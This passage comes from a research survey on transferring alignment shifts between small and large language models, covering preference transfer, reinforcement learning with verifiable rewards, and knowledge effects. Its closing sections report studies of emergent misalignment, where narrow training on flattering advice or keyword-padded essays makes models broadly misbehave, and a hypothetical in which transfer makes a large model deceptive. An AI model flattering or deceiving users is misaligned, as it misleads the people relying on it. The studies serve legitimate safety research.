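Zhu and colleagues suggest that a small model's size limits how well it can use its alignment and that a larger model doesn't have this limit. They also state that their study doesn't explain the amplification.

Some of the apparent amplification comes from measuring gains in percentage points. Win rates near zero are hard to raise, so a fairer comparison uses odds, the ratio of wins to losses. In the best-known result, the small model's rise from 2.4% to 4.0% multiplies its odds by 1.7, and the large model's rise from 39.7% to 49.6% multiplies its odds by 1.5, so there is no amplification by this measure. The models fine-tuned on public chat data still show amplification, with odds rising about threefold for the small model and about sevenfold for the large one. In the Llama test, the small model's odds fell while the large one's rose.

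The strength setting, γ, explains more. Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment without a size difference, using a 7B model's own DPO shift to retrain that model from its starting point. With Qwen2.5-72B as judge, DPO had raised the model's Arena-Hard score from 4.7% to 11.2%. Copying the shift at γ = 1 gave 10.9%, close to the DPO score, as expected. Strengthening it with γ = 0.1 gave 15.3%, so a stronger shift helped even when it didn't come from a smaller model.

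However, with the same judge and again at γ = 0.1, the 1.5B model's shift brought the 7B model to 27.7%, far above the 15.3% from the 7B model's own shift. If alignment had changed both sizes in the same way, the two scores should have been about equal. The small model's shift seems to have worked better on the 7B model, which favours transfer but is evidence against equal shifts.

The two shifts may have differed mainly in overall size. Zhu and colleagues tried DPO penalties from 0.05 to 3, and a lower penalty lets a model move further from its starting point. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) transfer shifts between reasoning models. They point out that the size of a shift depends on both the reward and the penalty, and that nobody can recover either from the two models alone. A fixed strength is therefore unlikely to suit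 every pair, and their method adjusts it during training. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also treats the strength as a setting to choose.

Another part of the gain may come from judges that reward length and formatting. Transfer raised Arena-Hard by ten points, but hardly changed the 7B Instruct model's scores for general knowledge (69.9% before, 69.4% after) or GSM8K (77.9% both times). Better presentation could raise the Arena-Hard score without changing the other two. On AlpacaEval 2, which also uses an AI judge, the raw win rate rose by 20.0 points and the length-corrected rate by 16.3, which suggests that longer answers account for about a fifth of the gain. The correction does not cover headings, lists or a confident tone, and Zhu and colleagues report no Arena-Hard scores adjusted for style.

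Longer answers alone probably don't explain the gains from an alignment shift. In experiments with 3B models from the Llama and Qwen families, *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* varied the weight given to the shift during generation. Increasing the weight made answers clearly better but left their length about the same. The same paper reports that ordinary DPO raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score on Arena-Hard by 10.5 points, and by 11.9 points on a version that controls for style. This kind of training can therefore improve more than formatting, although neither experiment measured a shift after its transfer to a larger model.

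Those DPO results also raise doubts about the comparison with direct alignment. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, DPO did not improve Qwen2-7B-Instruct's Arena-Hard score at any of the six penalties they tried. They suggest that the model's original training may already have included the UltraFeedback data, or that training on it did some harm. In the 3B experiments, where DPO worked well, the models were trained on their own answers rather than on text from other models. With SimPO, a variant of DPO, direct training lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score from 50.3% to 3.5% or less, while transfer from a 1B model raised it to 52.6%. WSPO therefore looks easier to get right, which matters in practice, but doing better than a failed direct method does not show that transfer is as good as direct alignment done well.

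The data may also have contributed, because WSPO trains on the responses that raters preferred. Zhu and colleagues checked this by training on the rejected responses instead. With Qwen2.5-72B as judge, Qwen2-7B-Instruct still rose from 34.4% to 40.3%, compared with 45.2% when trained on the preferred responses. Training on the worse responses still produced more than half of the gain, so much of it must have come from the shift.

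### Other families and wider gaps

Adding one model's shift to another usually requires a shared vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* removes this requirement by converting each model's predictions from tokens to bytes. Adding the shift of OLMo 2 1B to Llama 3.1 8B, a model from a different developer, consistently gave better results than either the 8B base model or the 1B aligned model alone. A shift can therefore be useful outside its own model family, but without an 8B model aligned by the same recipe for comparison, we can't tell how much of the benefit was lost in the transfer.

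Proxy-tuning can also do worse than using either model alone when the two models differ a lot in what they learned in pretraining, according to *Improving Proxy Transfer via Intermediate Proxy Tuning*. To counter this, the paper uses a third model to guide the small model's training, which improved accuracy after transfer by up to 5%. The tests covered text prediction, topic classification and question answering, not chat, but a difference in pretrained knowledge is also the reason to use a large base model.

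Another way to limit the damage is to use the small model for less of the answer. In *Well Begun is Half Done* (2025), a small aligned model writes only the opening, and the large base model continues. The small model's weaker knowledge then can't alter the probabilities later in the answer, but any benefit its alignment might have had there is also lost.

Falcon has the widest size gap in these chat experiments, from 7B to 180B, a factor of about 26. Up-scaling achieved 58% of the gain in factuality on both sets of prompts, and 25% and 39% of the gain in helpfulness. Llama 2, with a tenfold gap, did somewhat better on factuality and about the same on helpfulness. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the 0.5B source helped the 7B model about half as much as the 1.5B source did. These results are consistent with transfer gradually weakening as the size gap widens, but Falcon and Llama 2 also differ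 in training data and alignment, and the 0.5B model had gained nothing from its own DPO training.

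## Changes in reasoning, knowledge and values

Most of the experiments so far transferred the habits of a chat assistant, the kind of model Zhou and colleagues had in mind when they proposed the hypothesis in 2023. Developers now devote much of post-training to reasoning, such as solving competition mathematics problems and writing working code, and they want a model's values to hold in situations the training data did not cover. These changes may take no more data than a polite tone does, but they may be harder to transfer between model sizes, since good reasoning depends on a model's abilities and admitting ignorance depends on its knowledge.

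### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Much of the recent progress in reasoning comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) examine in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The model writes a complete solution to a problem. A program gives the solution a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the known answer, or if the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. Nobody has to write example solutions or say which of two answers they prefer.

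GRPO, a standard algorithm for this, judges each solution against others for the same problem. The model writes a group of solutions, and solution i receives the advantage

A_i = (r_i − average r) / (standard deviation of r)

where r is the reward. If one solution in eight is right, its advantage is about +2.6 and each wrong one gets about −0.4. Training raises the probability of the first and lowers the others. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model then learns nothing from the problem, although problems it never solves are the ones that would extend its ability.

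### Could the base model already do it?

Yue and colleagues tested whether RLVR teaches new reasoning by measuring pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, it has a more than 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@1 measures what a user can expect from a single answer, while pass@256 roughly measures what the model can solve at all.

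They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, to versions trained by RLVR on mathematics. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Each base model could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that its trained version could solve.

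Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and after training it always solves one and never the other. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 50%, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. Practitioners report a milder case in *What Broke & Why* (2026), where reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the first attempt by about two points and lowered the share of problems solved within 64 attempts by about three.

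Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the problems that the base model rarely got right. On GSM8K, 24 of 25 such problems had at least one properly reasoned solution, and on AIME 2024, five of the six clear cases did. They found the same pattern in programming, where guessing hardly ever passes the tests, so guessing can't be the main explanation.

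It is harder to say how many attempts should count. Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, though not in any realistic number of attempts. If a model solves a problem only once in 256 attempts, a user without an answer key cannot tell which attempt is right, so the ability is of little practical use.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, improved a base model's single answers without an answer key. Their method aims to sample from the power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole response to a power α and then rescales. With α = 4, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

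The power distribution differs from the usual way of making a model less random, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a base model begins with step A 40% of the time and always finishes it the same way. The other 60% of the time it begins with step B, which leads to three equally likely endings. With α = 2, sharpening the first token gives A a weight of 0.4² and B a weight of 0.6², so B is chosen 69% of the time. The power distribution gives A a weight of 0.4² and B a weight of 3 × 0.2², so A is chosen 57% of the time. It favours a step that leads to one likely solution over a step that leads to several unlikely ones.

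Nobody can compute the power distribution directly, because that would require summing over every possible response. Karan and Du instead start with an ordinary response, choose a random point in it and have the model rewrite everything after that point. They keep the new version with a probability that depends on how likely it is under the model compared with the old one, and repeat this many times as the response grows. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the results nearly matched those of GRPO. On programming and open-ended requests, which the GRPO training had not covered, they were sometimes better.

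Vergara-Browne and colleagues count this result as evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, and it fits the elicitation reading well. The procedure contains no information about mathematics or programming, so any ability it brings out in those areas must already have been in the model.

The procedure seems to bring out less on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried it on Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama 3.2 3B. On MATH-500, it raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points, compared with about 13 for RLVR. On AIME, where they tested the two Qwen models, it gave no consistent improvement, and the share of answers that never reached a conclusion rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

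That may be the fault of the procedure rather than the base models. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sample Where You Struggle* that the procedure wastes most of its rewriting because it picks points evenly across the text, while the power distribution differs from the ordinary one mainly at a few points where the model is uncertain. Their version concentrates on those points and ran up to 12.6 times as fast with similar or better accuracy. So Zhang and colleagues have shown that a practical sampler does not reproduce what RLVR achieves on hard problems, but a better sampler might.

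### Evidence that training adds ability

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) challenges the view that reinforcement learning only selects among things the base model already does. The researchers chose a behaviour that Qwen3-1.7B produced about 0.5% of the time. Training failed when they rewarded only complete success, but the rate rose to nearly 50% when they also rewarded partial progress (a dense reward). In another experiment, rewarding each correct step of a reasoning problem brought a base model to over 90%.

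This shows that the reward can matter a great deal, but it is weaker evidence of new ability than it looks. A behaviour with a probability of 0.5% would appear at least once in 256 attempts about 72% of the time, so the base model could probably already do it by the pass@256 standard. Rewarding the intermediate steps also requires someone to know them, so some of what the model learned came from the people who designed the reward.

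Cai and colleagues used pass@256 as the test. They measured how many attempts a model needed to solve each training problem, then chose ten problems that it solved only after 32 or more attempts and ten that were just beyond its reach at 256. A stronger model wrote structured solutions to these 20 problems, and they fine-tuned the weaker model on the solutions before running GRPO. They ran this cycle three times. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

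With ordinary RLVR, Yue and colleagues did not find a gain like the one at 256 attempts. But the teacher's solutions probably account for much of this gain, and Yue and colleagues had already found that a teacher can extend the range of problems a model can solve. They tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on long solutions by its much stronger R1 model. It did better than the base model at every number of attempts. Also, at least three of the five starting models in Cai and colleagues' experiments had already gone through post-training, so their results are weaker evidence of what pretraining alone provides.

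The two sides therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. When the only signal is whether the final answer is right, training seems mostly to help the model often solve problems it used to solve only rarely. Training can also teach the model to solve problems it practically never solved before when a teacher's solutions or step-by-step rewards supply outside information. Modern post-training often includes both kinds of training, so "elicitation" describes the first kind better than it describes post-training as a whole.

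Cai and colleagues' result also weakens the inference that training on little data changes a model only a little. They used sixty problems with model solutions, far fewer than LIMA's thousand examples, but together with reinforcement learning these moved the limit of what the models could solve.

### A few tokens that decide the answer

Zhang and colleagues also measured which token choices produce the gain from RLVR. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated solutions mostly with the base model. Wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, they used the trained model's token, and otherwise they sampled a token from the base model.

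The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens. In Lin and colleagues' counts for chat models, by contrast, the aligned model's top token differed from the base model's at 18% to 22% of positions. The two counts used different texts, but RLVR appears to have changed fewer choices than chat training did while nearly doubling the score. Almost all of the improvement came with the borrowed tokens:

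| What the base model received | AIME accuracy | Share of RLVR's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 0% |
| The opening word "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| "Alright", then its own top token wherever the two models disagreed | 14.7% | 51% |
| The trained model's token wherever the two models disagreed | 18.4% | 91% |
| RLVR training | 19.3% | 100% |

Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered about a third of the gain from training, even though the word looks purely stylistic. The trained model nearly always opens with "Alright, I have this problem", and the word probably prompts the base model to use a more careful approach it had already learned in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that traces this cue to Qwen3's training data. If so, other model families might need a different word.

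The later tokens matter more, and they are harder to describe as style. In one AIME problem, the base model missed the overlap between two families of solutions. With the borrowed tokens, it checked for the overlap and got the right answer. Forcing the base model to use its own most probable token at the same positions helped only slightly, so the benefit came mostly from the trained model's choice of tokens. Zhang and colleagues also could not reproduce the benefit with fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait", which reasoning models use when they recheck their work.

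Each borrowed token also affects the text after it, because the base model continues from that token. Solutions grew from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200, nearly as long as the trained model's, although the base model generated 96% of the text.

Other researchers have found that these changes cluster where the base model is unsure. Zhang and colleagues cite Wang and others (2025), who found that reinforcement learning mainly affects a minority of high-entropy tokens, where several continuations are plausible. Fei and colleagues found a similar pattern in chat models, but the choice there was often between two ways of beginning a sentence, whereas in mathematics it can be between two methods, only one of which works.

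Borrowing tokens kept more of the base model's variety than training did. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that RLVR narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

### What a small model's reasoning shift contains

Zhang and colleagues took tokens from a trained model of the same size as the base model. Cross-scale transfer would rely on a smaller trained model instead, and the elicitation reading gives a strong reason to expect problems with that.

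Suppose that RLVR did nothing except sharpen, so that a trained model's probability for each response y is its base model's probability raised to the power α and rescaled. The alignment shift would then be

shift(y) = (α − 1) × log base(y) + constant

The shift consists entirely of the base model's own preferences. Adding a small model's shift to a large base model therefore gives

transferred(y) ∝ large base(y) × small base(y)^(α − 1)

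With α = 4, the transfer gives the small base model's preferences three times as much weight as the large one's. Suppose a problem has one right and one wrong solution, and the large base model gives the right one a probability of 60% while the small one gives it 30%. Sharpening the large model directly would raise that probability from 60% to 84%, whereas transferring the small model's shift would lower it to 11%.

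So even if post-training taught nothing new and followed the same rule at every size, the shifts in small and large models would not match, because it would sharpen each model's existing beliefs, which differ. A developer could apply the rule directly to the large model and would not need the small one.

Real RLVR also uses the answer key, which gives a small model information that its base version lacked. But the small model gets this information only for problems that it sometimes solves. Yue and colleagues used eight attempts per problem in their training runs. A small model that succeeds 0.5% of the time would fail all eight attempts 96% of the time and learn nothing from them. A large model that succeeds 20% of the time would succeed at least once in eight attempts 83% of the time. The small model's shift is therefore likely to be least informative on the hard problems for which someone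 would want the large model.

Zhang and colleagues applied the same recipe to the 4B and 8B Qwen3 models. Both gained about 13 points on MATH-500. On the harder AIME problems, the 4B model gained 11 points for 2024 and 13 for 2025, while the 8B model gained 7 and 5. Each year has only 30 problems, so chance could explain part of the difference. Even equal gains would not show that the same choices had changed in both models.

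Attempts to transfer reasoning between models of different sizes have had some success. Liu and colleagues used proxy-tuning to get about half the benefit of direct training in school mathematics, although their small model had learned from worked solutions rather than from RLVR. One might expect roughly this result if the small model can supply useful habits, such as setting out the calculation, but not the decisions that depend on following a difficult argument. Part of a reasoning shift may be as easy to transfer as a greeting, since a small model could supply a single word such as "Alright", or the developer could type it.

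### Facts that only one model knows

Knowledge raises a similar problem, though it depends on whether the change came from the training data or from the small model's own limits. Suppose a small model learns a recent fact during alignment training, and its probability for the correct answer rises from 1% to 90%. This multiplies the odds of that answer by about 900. If the fact was also missing from the large base model's training data, and that model also gives the answer a probability of 1%, transfer raises it to 90%. New facts can therefore transfer as well as style, provided both models start with the same probability for the correct answer.

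If the large model already gave the correct answer 90% of the time, the same shift would push it to 99.99%. Training the large model directly would have changed it much less, since there was little left to learn. The difference between the two changes is large but does no harm to this answer.

Errors in the data behave differently from errors in the model. Suppose the training data contained a false answer and the small model learned it, with the same change in odds. A large model that had given the false answer only 0.5% of the time would now give it about 82% of the time. Direct training on the same data would probably teach the large model the same error, so the error would come from the data rather than from the transfer.

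The damage specific to transfer comes from training a behavior that depends on the model's own knowledge. For example, a developer might train a small model to admit when it doesn't know something. On a question about an obscure chemical, the probability that the small model says it doesn't know rises from 5% to 70%, as intended. The large base model knows the answer, but it also says it doesn't know 5% of the time. Transfer raises this to 70%, whereas direct training would have left the large model answering the question. Under direct training, both models would learn the same rule, "say so if you don't know", but they would respond differently to this question because only the large model knows the answer.

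This may be why strengthening the small model's shift made Liu and colleagues' large model less informative on TruthfulQA.

Reasoning from a newly learned fact is also harder than repeating it, as Raghavendra and colleagues showed in tests with recent news. A shift learned from training on such a fact would presumably help a large model state it, but would help less with working out its consequences. The large model might work these out itself if it first stated the fact in its answer.

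### The same data in different models

The most relevant evidence on values comes from attempts to predict when training will make a model misbehave. Training on examples with a narrow flaw sometimes makes a model misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 models on up to 32 datasets, most of them with 1,000 examples, and tested each model for 16 kinds of misbehaviour. One dataset consisted of business advice that flattered the user, and in another a tutor padded essays with keywords to satisfy a marking scheme.

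Chen and colleagues measured each kind of misbehaviour with 200 multiple-choice questions, and the model answered each question 20 times. In one question, a user asks whether their plan to put all their savings into high-risk investments is smart, and the flattering option calls it an excellent strategy. The researchers counted a kind of misbehaviour as having emerged if the model chose the bad option significantly more often after training, and if the increase was larger than when they trained the same model on harmless data, such as questions about astronomy.

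If all models responded alike, the dataset and the kind of misbehaviour would be enough to predict the outcome, apart from noise. Chen and colleagues divided up the variation in outcomes among the 12 weaker models:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Kind of misbehaviour | 8% |
| Dataset | 33% |
| Model | 19% |
| Remainder | 40% |

The dataset mattered more than the model, which is encouraging for transfer, but the model also mattered. By this calculation, cases where a dataset affected one model and not another could account for at most the remaining 40%, because that remainder also includes noise. Repeating the multiple-choice test would have changed only about 2% of the outcomes in the separate test set, which suggests that the test added little noise, though the training runs could have added more.

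Chen and colleagues also tested whether results from weak models help predict misbehaviour in stronger ones. They asked AI models to forecast whether training on a given dataset would lead to misbehaviour in the five most capable of the 17 models. The forecasters' score was the probability of ranking a case where misbehaviour emerged above one where it did not, so guessing would give 0.5. They scored 0.57 to 0.64 without results from other models, and 0.72 to 0.76 when they also saw weaker models' results on the same dataset. Different models therefore respond to the same data in partly similar ways. However, a simple statistical model scored 0.80 using an AI's reading of the dataset and no results from other models trained on that dataset.

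Deleting risky training examples worked better than random deletion for one model but not for another. Chen and colleagues removed either the 244 of 1,000 ordinary chat examples that their system had flagged as risky or 244 chosen at random. With the flagged examples removed, training raised Qwen3.5-4B's rate of bad answers by 0.9 points, compared with 4.1 after random deletion. For GPT-4.1, random deletion was slightly better, with a rise of 0.7 points compared with 1.2. That difference is too small to matter much in practice, but the contrast between the models suggests that results on a small model may not hold for a larger one.

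These experiments are a limited test of transfer. The 17 models came from several developers, so differences between them reflect more than size. Chen and colleagues also chose training settings separately for each model and did not train every model on every dataset. Most importantly, two models can both become more flattering while their token probabilities change in quite different ways, and transfer would require those changes to match too.

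In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) downloaded 121 adapters for Qwen3-14B and 92 for Gemma3-12B-it that people had made for their own purposes. An AI judge scored how far each adapted model complied with 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, and the researchers subtracted the original model's score.

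On average, the adapted models became less safe in many categories. The declines for Qwen3-14B were relatively large for disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud. However, both families became somewhat safer on requests to infringe copyright. Within the same category, the size and sometimes the direction of the change differed between the two families. But the adapters were mostly different for the two models, so different training data could explain this as easily as different responses to the same data. The variation within each family is more useful. In many categories, the spread between adapters was larger than the average change, so researchers could infer little from the starting model about how further training had changed its safety.

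Producing a behaviour with little training does not ensure that it will generalise in the same way everywhere. LIMA acquired its response style from a thousand examples, and the same number was enough to make misbehaviour emerge in some of Chen and colleagues' models. Both changes are superficial if judged by the amount of data they required. Yet the same examples could produce one kind of misbehaviour in one of Chen and colleagues' models, several in another and none in a third.

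Differences in how small and large models generalise matter more for values than for greetings, because developers care most about situations they did not train or test for. Suppose that training on flattering advice makes a small model both flattering and deceptive, but would make a large model only flattering. Transferring the small model's shift could then make the large model deceptive too. A small model might also generalise well from examples of honesty, but only in situations it can understand. Its shift would then offer a more capable model little guidance in situations that the small model cannot understand.
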